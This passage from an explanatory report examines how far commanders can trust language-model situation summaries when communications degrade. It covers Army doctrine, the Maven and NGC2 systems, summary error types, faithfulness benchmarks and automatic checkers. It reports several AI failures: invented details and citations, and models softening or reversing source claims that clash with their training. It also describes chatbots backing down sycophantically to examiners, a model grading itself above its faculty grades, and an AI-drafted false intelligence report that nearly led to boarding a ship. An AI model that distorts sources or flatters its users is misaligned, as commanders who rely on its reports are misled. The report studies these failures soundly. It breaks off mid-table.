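# Trust in machine-generated situation summaries for commanders under degraded communications

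## What a situation summary is and how degraded communications affect it

A situation summary is a short text or briefing that software produces from many reports to tell a decision maker, such as a military commander, what is happening now. The software is increasingly a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write fluent prose about the documents it is given. Staff officers used to do this work entirely by hand and still do much of it.

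A commander who reads a situation summary has usually seen few of the reports behind it. Whether the summary deserves trust depends on facts it may omit, such as who saw the enemy, how long ago, and which units have sent nothing since. These facts are harder to establish under degraded communications, when the radio and satellite links that carry the reports slow down or fail.

### Picture, report and estimate

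Headquarters kept track of a fight long before language models, and a machine-written summary draws on the products they already had.

The operational picture is the shared record, usually a map with symbols, of where a force believes its own units, the enemy and important events are. The US Army calls it the common operational picture. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the Army's manual on command and control, defines it as a display of relevant information that each headquarters tailors to its needs, using data shared by more than one command. A brigade and the division above it can therefore see different pictures of the same ground. The Army warns its officers that the picture is often partly or wholly wrong, because reports come late or contain mistakes and because the enemy tries to deceive. When the network fails, a command post goes back to paper maps and overlays, which take training to use well.

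A situation report is a fixed-format message in which a unit describes its condition and surroundings to the headquarters above it. In the Army Study Guide's *Commander's Situation Report [SITREP]*, line 14 covers the enemy and reconnaissance over the past day, and line 15 covers shortages of supplies. Line 16 covers the state of the unit's communications, but a unit whose link has failed cannot send it to explain why it has stopped reporting.

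Spot reports are shorter and go out as soon as someone sees something. On 17 January 1991, the day after the main air attacks on Iraq began, the commander of the US VII Corps heard over the radio that 55 Iraqi tanks had crossed the Kuwaiti border and were fighting Egyptian troops. The commanders of the corps's helicopter brigade and the nearest cavalry regiment heard the same report from the same officer. According to the Army manual, the brigade commander announced within seconds that he had alerted two battalions of Apaches, and the regiment's commander called to say that he had ordered a unit forward to find the enemy.

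The running estimate is the staff's continuous judgement of whether the operation is going as the commander intended and whether the force can support what comes next. Each staff section, such as intelligence or logistics, keeps one current and briefs the commander from it. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, staffs often skip the judgement and present raw data, which leaves the commander to do the analysis.

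Commanders want all this in condensed form because nobody can read it whole. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports officials' figure of about 6 million pages of text a day for one Pentagon system. Since before AI, Army commanders have named a few critical information requirements, which are questions whose answers bear on upcoming decisions, and their staffs have filtered for the answers. This filter can miss vital news that answers none of the questions because nobody foresaw it, so the U.S. Army wants soldiers to report such "exceptional information" at once, even when in doubt. Software that condenses strictly by the commander's stated requirements could drop this information.

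### From the sighting to the commander

The Army says commanders should go forward and see for themselves partly because information is delayed and distorted as it passes through the chain of command, and a machine-written summary adds another step to that chain.

A situation summary begins with an observation by a soldier or a sensor. A scout counts vehicles through dust, or software labels shapes in a drone's video. The scout can miscount, mistake trucks for tanks or name the wrong crossroads, and only another look at the ground can correct these errors. The observation time, when the scene was seen or recorded, is easy to lose because every later step adds its own timestamp.

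Someone then turns the sighting into a report and sends it. Soldiers in a hurry leave out the observation time or round it, and the message may wait in a queue until the link can carry it. People also slant what they send. The Army tells commanders that they will be poorly informed and will plan on faulty assumptions if their subordinates dread bringing them bad news.

At the receiving headquarters, software files the report in a database with thousands of others. There it can lose its provenance, the record of who observed something, by what means, and how the report reached the reader. If the database keeps only the name of the last sender, a relayed report looks like a new one. This leads to circular reporting, in which one observation arrives by several routes and readers mistake it for several. A database that sorts by arrival time can also place an old sighting delayed by a bad link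 above a newer one.

The language model works from all or part of what the database holds. It can omit a report, blend two into one, or add a detail that no report contains. Three officers of the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade described such errors for the Modern War Institute after an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in which AI tools drafted the brigade's orders. The drafts were in clean doctrinal prose but contained wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the map lines units use to coordinate movement), invented names for control measures, and travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. Orders differ from summaries, and the officers gave no counts, so their account is evidence of the kinds of error but not of how common they are.

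A staff officer should read the draft before the commander does. At Fort Polk, the section chiefs caught the tools' mistakes because they checked all the output before treating it as valid. An exhausted officer with a briefing in four minutes may check less. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Finally, the commander can misread a correct text. "Likely" may mean 60 per cent to the officer who wrote it and 90 per cent to the commander. Numerical probabilities help only if the software is calibrated, meaning that statements it marks as 80 per cent probable turn out to be true about 80 per cent of the time.

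Early errors get harder to spot as reports are passed along. A scout's "maybe ten, could be tanks, a while ago" can reach the end of the chain as "Ten enemy tanks hold the crossroads."

### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

The most widespread American system is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a program the Pentagon launched in 2017. The government owns it and Palantir develops it. The software combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps on one display. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that every US combatant command uses it. These commands are the headquarters that run operations in a region or a function such as transport. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) put the number of users above 100,000 in September 2026. A March 2026 Pentagon memo set out to make the system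 a program of record, a status that brings stable funding (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026).

Maven is used both to file situation reports and to produce summaries for commanders. Terrill reported in October 2026 that the Marine Corps had replaced its manual process for filing the reports with a Maven application. At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, a tool gives the commander a summary of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds. An official there said the work used to take four to five people hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) took those figures from a single interview. It included no independent check on the time saved and did not report how often the summary was right.

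Fifteen seconds is fast enough for most headquarters, which settles an older worry about latency. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, judged summarising to be among the most direct military uses of the technology. They had Microsoft's Copilot, then running on GPT-4 Turbo, condense a handbook and a mission report, and it did well. When they asked about situation reports, its output listed latency and over-reliance among the risks, and its answers to further questions described it as better suited to long-term analysis than to events in progress. This is weak evidence, because it is a model's assessment of itself and the answers to the same questions changed from one day to the next. Most of the remaining delay is in the reports.

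The language model is only one component of Maven, as Defense One (2026) pointed out in March after a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and press accounts turned to Anthropic's Claude. The model can also change. That same month, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reported a Marine colonel's statement that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, following Pentagon guidance. An officer may therefore read summaries from an unfamiliar model on a familiar screen, and the old model's good record applies only partly to the new one.

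The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is broader and less finished. The Army wants it to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with a single shared body of data. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog agency, divides it into four layers: transport (radios and satellite links), infrastructure (computers and storage), data, and the applications that soldiers see. NGC2's common operating picture was still in development in August 2026. So far, its role in summaries is mostly to supply data, because whatever a model writes for an Army commander will depend on what the data layer has received. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) reports that Army officials also want AI to reduce the time staff spend sifting information.

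Two divisions began trying out prototypes in 2025. The Army declared NGC2 ready to scale after a large desert exercise in July 2026, though the general whose division had used it there called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). III Armored Corps began to receive the transport and infrastructure layers in September, and by mid-October the Army was delivering the software to I Corps in the Pacific, according to Ceder's *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026). The tentative goal is to equip eleven divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

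GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025, is a web portal to commercial chatbots for general office work. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) noted that by September 2026 it offered models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. An officer can ask a chatbot there to summarize a set of documents, but the summary can be no more complete than those documents.

### How links fail

These systems may have to work in conditions that US forces call DDIL, short for denied, degraded, intermittent and limited (some officials read the last letter as "low bandwidth"). A denied link carries nothing because an enemy or the terrain blocks it. A degraded link carries traffic slowly or with errors, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a limited one has little bandwidth. The US Army tells commanders to assume that communications will fail at some point in any operation.

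Those words describe the link, but a person reading a summary needs to know what the bad link has done to the reports. The same text can hide four kinds of damage.

Delay makes reports late but leaves their content intact. Staffs track it with the age of information, which is the time since the observation in the newest report they have received. If a scout saw something fifty minutes ago and the message arrived a minute ago, the information is fifty minutes old.

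Partial loss means that only some messages get through. Voice may pass while images fail, or one battalion's reports may arrive while its neighbour's do not. The summary's coverage is the set of units, sensors and areas that have reported within a stated period. Partial loss reduces this coverage, but the summary can be as long and read as smoothly as before.

In the extreme case, a unit goes silent. The enemy may be jamming it, its radio may have broken, or it may no longer exist. It may also have stopped transmitting on purpose, since the war in Ukraine has shown that even a small signal can bring an attack within minutes (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The database receives nothing in any of these cases, so it can't show which one occurred.

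False traffic is the only kind of damage that leaves the link appearing to work normally. An enemy can imitate a friendly station, send false positions to a navigation receiver, or stage a scene for a drone to film. More bandwidth does not help, because it delivers the false information faster.

A failing link can also cut a headquarters off from the model itself. The Fort Polk officers noted that their tools ran in the cloud, over connections a real enemy would attack. The usual solution is an edge model, which runs on local hardware with the unit, but that hardware is modest. The Army's project manager for data and AI told Heininger that computing for AI is nearly unlimited at the strategic level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story." So a commander who loses the link may get summaries from a smaller model working from fewer reports.

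The Army has begun to test for this. In one of the monthly NGC2 exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, simulated jamming cut a cavalry squadron off from the division's cloud. Its commander, Shawn Scott, said in Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army 4th Infantry Division tests next-generation command systems* that his soldiers kept tracking the battle on their own equipment and that data flowed both ways again once the link came back. Defense One (2026) reported in February that a hostile team would next attack the system without warning, and the exercise in May did include cyber and electromagnetic attacks. According to GAO, evaluators of an exercise in January and February wrote that the links held up but had not faced their full load, and they left testing of how the data layer and cloud work together under simulated DDIL for later events. Scott's account is encouraging about the squadron but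 does not cover what the division's picture showed about it during the outage.

### A brigade at 10:30

In a fictional example, a brigade has several battalions in the field, including A and C, and software that writes a situation summary for the brigade commander.

| Time | Event | What the brigade's database holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Battalion C reports ten enemy tanks at a crossroads | One report |
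| 10:05 | Battalion C's link fails | One report |
| 10:20 | Battalion A passes on a report of ten tanks at the same crossroads | Two reports |
| 10:30 | The commander reads the summary | Two reports |

Suppose the summary reads, "Two battalions report ten enemy tanks at the crossroads." Each word matches the database. But A may have picked up C's message on a local radio and relayed it, in which case the brigade has one sighting, at least thirty minutes old. Or A's own scouts may have seen the tanks at 10:20, which would give the brigade a second, independent sighting, ten minutes old. A's scouts may even have seen a different column, in which case the enemy has twenty tanks in the area. The two entries look the same in all three cases, and the sentence fits the first two equally well.

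The sentence mentions Battalion C only as a source. Battalion C last reported twenty-five minutes ago, with ten tanks nearby. Its silence since then may be the most important fact the brigade has, and no incoming report contains it.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers on automation distinguish trust from reliance. *Trust in Automation* (John Lee and Katrina See, 2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the person accepts the output, checks it or ignores it. A commander may act on a summary they have little faith in because nothing else has arrived, or check one they trust because there is time.

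In *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it where it would help. They also described abuse, in which managers and designers automate a task without regard to the people who must work with the result. An example would be a headquarters that brought in summary software and dismissed the officers who used to check the reports.

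Lee and See connected the two ideas by arguing that trust exceeding a system's capability leads to misuse, and trust falling short of it leads to disuse. Calibrated trust matches the system's capability, so it rises and falls with the system's reliability in current conditions. They also considered how quickly trust follows a change in capability, which matters for the brigade. Its summary drew on battalion C at 10:00 but not from 10:05 onward, though the software, screen and prose style stayed the same. A commander who had found the summaries right all morning had learned how they perform with working links. For trust to fall at the right moment, the commander has to find out, from the summary or a staff officer, that reports from C have stopped arriving.

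## How a language model writes a situation summary and where it goes wrong

In the brigade example, the 10:30 summary looked like every other summary that morning because the software did the same work on fewer reports. The software collects reports, selects some of them, generates text from the selection and, in better systems, checks the text against the reports. If one step leaves something out, a later step can seldom restore it.

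### From reports to a draft

Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025) give a detailed public account of these steps in *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, which describes a disaster-relief system that writes crisis reports without human help. They ran it on 1,117 documents from the UN's ReliefWeb service, news outlets and other sites, covering 13 events.

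The system first collects every document about one country published in one week, so an article published this week about last week's flood counts as this week's news. A command post that filters reports by arrival time has the same problem.

To select material, the software cuts each document into paragraphs of four sentences, and a small language model turns each paragraph into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then groups paragraphs with similar lists into topics, such as shelter or disease, that nobody has to name beforehand. The algorithm treats isolated paragraphs as noise. That is useful for repetitive news articles, but in a headquarters it could also treat the only scout report of bridging equipment as noise.

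GPT-4o then generates questions about each cluster, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, discards those that are political, vague, mainly historical or about another country. For each remaining question, a search retrieves the best-matching paragraphs and a model answers from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This keeps the model's input short and relevant, but a paragraph that the search ranks too low never reaches the model. For example, a search for enemy armour might miss a report of "engine noise and fresh track marks".

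The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the instructions, the retrieved reports and the words already written. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats until the text ends. Both the reports and patterns from training strongly affect these probabilities. Suppose a scout reported "ten tanks" and the training texts that mentioned this enemy's tanks usually named a type. The output may then read "ten T-72 tanks", although no step in the process looked up the type.

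The answers include citations so that readers can check them. Citation precision and recall were both just above 76 per cent. Precision usually means the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany, and recall the share of sentences that their citations fully support. On those definitions, just under a quarter of citations did not support their sentence, and just under a quarter of sentences lacked full support. Humanitarian professionals still preferred the reports to those of competing systems. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may cite better. Whatever the model, the citation scores do not cover the executive summary at the top, because a separate step writes it alongside the questions and answers. A hurried reader may read only that summary.

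### Copying sentences, filling a form or writing prose

Software can also build a summary by extraction, which means copying whole sentences out of the reports. Extraction cannot invent a tank type, and it keeps the scout's "maybe." But a copied sentence can mislead without its context. "They pulled back at dawn" doesn't tell the reader who pulled back if the summary omits the previous sentence, which named the unit. Extraction also leaves the reader to combine ten reports of one battle.

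Generated prose does that combining, and reads quickly. It is also open to every error described below.

A fixed template lies between the two. The software looks for the value that belongs on each line, as a clerk would when filling in the Army's situation report form. Empty lines are easy to see, and a person can check a number in a box faster than a number in a paragraph. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) applied this approach to military simulations. A single instruction to the model did not produce good reports, so the system extracted structured data first, analysed it in stages and used specialised tools to calculate metrics. The results scored well above a baseline for quality and formatting, but those scores are weaker evidence of accuracy than a count of factual errors. Templates also have no line for unexpected events, and the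 model may invent a value when it lacks the information to fill a line.

In the US Army War College's online journal, War Room (2026), a research team at the college proposed replacing generation altogether with what it called axiomatic AI. The system would retrieve facts from trusted sources, such as manuals, logistics databases and the unit's own operational picture, and apply formal logic to them. This would stop it from inventing facts, and it suits fuel stocks well. It is less suited to sightings, because the operational picture records what a scout believed, and the system would repeat any mistake in it.

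### Six kinds of error

The table gives an invented military example of each.

| Error | In the reports | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Ten tanks at the crossroads." | "Ten T-72 tanks hold the crossroads." |
| Omission | "Northern route open, mines on the shoulder." | "The northern route is open." |
| Merging two events | "Ambush at the ford, two wounded." "Ambush at the mill, one killed." | "An ambush at the ford killed one and wounded two." |
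| Dropped hedge | "Possibly a command post." | "A command post." |
| Wrong number | "Fifteen vehicles, five burning." | "Fifteen vehicles are burning." |
| Wrong time | "Seen 06:40, sent 09:10." | "Seen at 09:10." |

Researchers usually classify these errors differently. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) separates statements that cannot be verified from the source, wrong relations between things the source mentions, and sentences that contradict the source. The invented T-72 belongs to the first group and the muddled ambushes to the second. These categories apply only to sentences in the summary, so they do not cover the mines the summary left out. Finding omissions requires a separate test that starts from the reports.

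Selecting text by similarity tends to merge separate events. Two ambushes on the same morning produce similar paragraphs, so the clustering step groups them and the model receives them as a single topic. A reader who sees only the summary has no reason to suspect that there were two ambushes.

### How closely current models follow their sources

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, even if the source is false. Models have improved on this measure since 2020, when a large study found invented content in over 30 per cent of machine summaries (cited in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, 2026).

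Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting such errors, published a harder version of its summarisation test in late 2025. Models had to summarise more than 7,700 articles using only the text provided. Vectara's detector scored each summary between 0 and 1, and a score under 0.5 counted as a failure. The best model, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, failed on 3.3 per cent of articles. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 failed on more than 10 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro on 13.6 per cent. Models failed more often on longer and more complex articles. The failure rate does not reflect severity, so an invented adjective counts as much as an invented battalion. A headquarters that receives a summary every hour would get two or three flawed summaries a day at a 10 per cent failure rate, and fewer than one at 3.3 per cent.

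Vectara's researchers also had doubts about automatic detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduced FaithJudge, in which a language model grades summaries after seeing examples of errors that people had labelled. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gave hallucination rates from 6.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, an open Chinese model. On Google's FACTS Grounding test, which scores long answers about a supplied document, GPT-5 reached 69.6 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0 and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. So GPT-5 looks fairly reliable on one test and poor on another. The documents, the length of the answer and the judge all affect the score, so an officer who hears that a model is "90 per cent faithful" should ask how it was tested.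 All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their scores do not carry over to their successors.

A summary of field reports draws on many documents, but adding documents does not necessarily lead a model to invent more. *From Single to Multi* (2024) increased the number of news articles or conversations from 2 to 10, and for most models the amount of invented content changed by no more than 5 per cent. The inventions clustered in the later parts of the summaries. Those models are two years old, but the pattern would be easy to test on a current one. If it holds, and a summary covers a quiet flank last, the commander's information about that flank would be more likely to include invented content.

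*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models summarise a document faithfully when it contradicts what they learned in training. It used 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim, which agreed with the models' training in one version and conflicted with it in the other. The models were asked only to summarise, so they should have reported the claim as written even if it was false. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to about 99 per cent of the agreeing documents and 66.7 per cent of the conflicting ones. When the prompt asked it to reason step by step first, its faithfulness to the conflicting documents fell to 10.3 per cent, often because the output presented the source as satire or a thought experiment. All the models with safety training were less faithful to the conflicting documents, and the gap was usually bigger for the larger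 models in a family. Instructions to stay faithful did not close it.

How a model fails matters as much as how often it fails. On health, science and social topics, Claude Sonnet declined to summarise 46.6 per cent of the conflicting documents, and a reader notices a refusal. After one stage of training, Tulu-3 70B, an open model, reversed the claim without any signal in 46.9 per cent of such cases, which would leave a reader believing the opposite of the source.

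Most field reports are very different from these documents, which contained medical misinformation, social bias and false arithmetic. On contested questions where training had given the models no firm answer, every model was at least 86.6 per cent faithful under the plain prompt. A report of trucks on a road is probably closer to that case. Surprising reports are more worrying, because if manuals and maps all describe a marsh as impassable and a scout reports tanks crossing it, a model may soften the sentence the commander most needs. The study did not test this, but a unit could do so with a dozen invented reports.

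Reports can also conflict with each other. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave three models web passages on both sides of 100 contentious questions and split the answers into separate claims. About 51 per cent of GPT-5.4-Mini's claims were supported by one passage and contradicted by another, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-5.4-Nano and 54 per cent for the open model Qwen3-32B. Prompts that asked for balance lowered these rates by a point or two at best, and the most insistent prompt made Qwen3 worse. All three models are small, and the questions were chosen for their disagreement, so the rate for a day's spot reports would surely be lower. However, a unit that has lost its link to the cloud is likely to run a small model.

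### What military tests have covered

The best-known American tests measure what models know about war, and only indirectly how they summarise. In early 2026, panels at the US Army War College gave four commercial chatbots the oral examination that its students, mostly senior officers, must pass. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reported that all four passed, with Claude Opus 4.6 averaging an A and ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.2 averaging a B+.

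The mistakes were specific and well phrased. ChatGPT presented an outdated acquisition process as current and made up a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini gave the wrong name for the joint force's main operating concept. The examiners noticed because they teach the subject. All four chatbots also backed down when an examiner disagreed; Claude answered one challenge with "Of course. You're right." An officer will therefore learn little by asking the model whether it is sure of a summary, since its answer may change with or without a reason. The trial was small, with eight examiners who knew they were grading software, and the chatbots worked by voice without the course readings.

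The War Room team reported similar faults from its own testing, including fabrications, doctrine mixed with commentary, and confident misdescriptions of Army procedures. It gave no model names, sample or scores, so its account adds little evidence about how often these faults occur.

Summarising itself has had less attention. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier defence benchmarks mainly tested static knowledge or reasoning about scenarios. Its own benchmark covers eight kinds of question about doctrine and defence news, none of which involves summarising field reports. In intelligence work, the review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) concluded that most papers stop at drafting without reaching a verified product. In one evaluation it covered, models could structure a draft, but none wrote reports that analysts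 would accept on the hard question of who was behind an attack.

### Machine reports compared with professional ones

The closest test of the whole task again comes from disaster relief. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 261 machine-written situation reports with 121 issued by the UN and other humanitarian organisations. The reports covered Hurricanes Irma and Maria and the Puebla earthquake in 2017, the Kerala floods in 2018, and Cyclone Idai in 2019. Two DeepSeek models wrote the machine reports from at most 400 English-language tweets for each day.

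Kumar wanted to score the machine reports by what professionals put in theirs. A model labelled the types of information in the 56 professional reports on Idai, software grouped the 1,360 labels, and Kumar reviewed the 25 most widespread groups and approved a final list of 15 "slots". The slots are the report's date and issuer, the sources of its statements, casualties, displaced people, health, damage, food, water and sanitation, shelter, education, funding, access constraints, coordination, unmet needs and the response under way. Each machine report came from either a generic prompt or one that listed these slots as headings.

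A judge model then marked each slot as present (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0), and the average gave the report's completeness:

C = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₅) / 15

If the judge returned no usable mark for a slot, the slot was left out of both the sum and the divisor. A report with twelve slots present, two partial and one absent scores 13/15, or 0.87.

On Idai, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.827 and the professionals 0.821, a difference well within chance (p = 0.852). With GPT-5.6 Luna as judge, the professionals led by 0.845 to 0.819, and the two other judges also put them first. The judges read only the first 20,000 characters of each report, which cut short more than half of the professional reports on the three main events. When Kumar had 12 of the long ones judged in full, their scores rose by 0.056 on average, far more than the machine's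 lead of 0.006 with Gemini as judge. The near tie therefore probably overstates how well the machine did against the professionals.

The figures in the reports differed much more than the headings. Kumar searched for exact numbers and found that the machine reports contained 11.0 per cent of the same-day official figures on Idai, 5.4 per cent on Irma and 8.9 per cent on Maria. Coverage of casualty figures was higher, at 33.0, 52.1 and 12.5 per cent respectively. Someone skimming the headings would have thought the machine and official reports similar in scope, even though the machine reports lacked most of the official figures.

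The models copied their input fairly well. Between 85 and 90 per cent of the numbers in the machine reports appeared in that day's tweets, and a hand check of 25 such matches confirmed 24. Most official figures were never in the tweets. The search matched 14.3 to 19.6 per cent of them, but when Kumar checked 25 of these matches by hand, only 4 referred to the same thing, so the true share was lower. A better model could not have recovered numbers missing from its input. A brigade with a failed link has the same problem, and one radio call would help it more than a change of model.

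The machine reports scored 0.20 to 0.46 lower on the slot for the report's own date, number and issuing authority, under every judge and for every event (12 combinations). Kumar had expected this, since a tweet does not carry an agency's authority. In a headquarters, ordinary code could add the issuer and the time of writing to each summary, but the observation times have to come from the reports being summarized.

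Kumar also tested common automatic quality measures. ROUGE measures how much wording a text shares with a reference text, and BERTScore compares the embeddings of the two texts' words. On the three main events, one form of ROUGE was not significantly correlated with completeness, and BERTScore was negatively correlated with it (−0.43 to −0.47). Length explains part of the negative correlation, because longer reports filled more slots and scored lower on BERTScore. A model that rated each report's quality gave higher marks to the more complete reports on Idai but to the less complete ones on Irma and Maria. A procurement office that ranked tools by BERTScore could therefore choose the one that omits the most information.

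The study's machine reports all came from one family of models and a small labelled sample of English tweets. The slots mainly reflect the practice of one UN office, which wrote 44 of the 56 Idai reports. Only Kumar, who had also approved the slots, hand-checked the judges, on 100 items from one event. None of the 15 slots records whether a figure was confirmed, so the study did not penalise reports for dropping a hedge. Most of these limits do not apply to the number matching, which involves no judge. The percentages would differ for military units because they send their headquarters structured reports, but the same comparison could be run on any exercise with a known record of events.

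### Checking a draft against its reports

Most automatic checkers begin by splitting the text into claims. "Battalion C reports ten enemy tanks at the crossroads, and the northern route is open" contains at least four: the source of the report, the number of tanks, their location and the state of the route. The checker compares each claim with the reports, so it can find one wrong claim among three correct ones. But splitting can lose the connections between claims. "The enemy withdrew because the bridge fell" becomes two claims, that the enemy withdrew and that the bridge fell. The reports may support both, but the checker doesn't test whether one caused the other.

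The comparison is often done by an entailment model, a small program that reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored 1,800 summaries of clinical trials this way, counting a summary sentence as faithful if the model gave a probability above 0.5 that the trial record implied it. A summary with nine faithful sentences out of ten scores 0.9, even if the tenth gives the wrong dose. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* adds that a supported-or-unsupported label does not distinguish a loose paraphrase from a complete fabrication. A simpler check searches the source for every name in the summary. It catches an invented village but passes "Battalion A relieved Battalion C" when C relieved A.

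Citations to passages let an officer check a sentence against the scout's report in a few seconds. This works only for the sentences someone checks, and only if the citation leads to the right passage.

Where reports disagree, older measures pass a claim if any one document supports it. Liu and colleagues instead label every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim, and take the share of contradicting documents among those that bear on it:

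contradicting / (supporting + contradicting)

If three reports describe a bridge as intact and one as destroyed, the older measure gives "the bridge is intact" full marks, while this one gives it 1/4 and flags a conflict. With Gemini 3.5 Flash doing the labelling, the method found 90 per cent of the conflicts in 2,293 test examples, and 98 per cent of the conflicts it flagged were real. The flag is more useful to a headquarters than the ratio, because the three reports may all be copies of one sighting and the fourth may be the newest.

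Repeated sampling, which needs no documents, asks the model the same question several times and flags statements that change from one answer to the next. This relies on invented details varying and well-grounded ones recurring, so it misses any error the model makes every time. SelfCheckGPT, a method of this kind, caught 14.3 per cent of faulty answers in Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a table compiled in March 2026. A Vectara detector caught 26.9 per cent, with no false alarms, and the best method listed caught 71.8 per cent. If those rates hold elsewhere, a checker's failure to find errors is weak evidence that a summary has none, and error rates based on such detectors may be too low.

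A large language model can also act as the judge. Gemini agreed with the human verdict on 91 of Kumar's 100 hand-checked items. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.76 on professional reports to 0.47 on machine-written ones, so a judge needs testing on the kind of text it will judge. The judge should also be a different model from the writer. At the War College, Gemini graded its own performance A, A and A−, while the faculty gave it B, B and B+.

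All these methods start from the summary, so they miss omissions. A reverse check looks for each report's content in the summary, which would catch the omission of the mines on the shoulder. It still cannot find a subject that no input mentions, which is the kind of gap a unit leaves when it stops reporting. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 exercise at the War College in which students drafted a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the scenario, the students' papers nor the AI system they used mentioned Taiwan. The system ran on GPT-4o, an older model.

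A claim can also match its source and still be false. DefenseScoop reported that an AI tool for the Army's doctrine writers drew on an outdated manual while they were preparing a test. The user caught the error only through expertise, because the tool's output could have matched the manual word for word. In the brigade's case, "Two battalions report ten enemy tanks at the crossroads" splits into a report from A and a report from C. The database holds both, so an entailment model would pass them, each citation would open a real message, and repeated sampling would return the same sentence every time. If A had only relayed C's message, these checks could reveal that only if the database had recorded where A's report came from.

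## Tracing each statement to its source

Automatic checks compare a summary with the database, so they work only as well as the database's record of where each report came from. According to CNN, the US military came close to boarding a Chinese ship in spring 2026 because of a report whose readers did not know how its main claim originated.

### The report on the Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes the incident, citing unnamed sources.

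Intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list, came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot drew on open sources and secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, military decision-makers habitually treat reports in that format as reliable.

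The military then began preparing to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces passages in which four of CNN's sources described the plan to intercept, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked into the report only just before the operation, when they learned that a chatbot had helped produce it and found the mistake. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war."

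CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick."

The Pentagon did not answer CNN's request for comment. After CNN's story was published, an official told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not discuss specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning", and that it remains committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The Spanish news agency Europa Press received the same answer (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). The statement neither confirms nor denies the episode, but if CNN's sources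 are right, the verification came after aircraft had taken off.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate. Their letter, as quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, relies on the press accounts and adds no evidence.

### What each rewriting removes

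The intelligence report is not public. The example below uses an invented cargo to show how a doubtful inference can become a flat statement in two steps.

| Stage | Invented text | What its reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | "40 vacuum pumps, industrial" | Whether the crates match the list |
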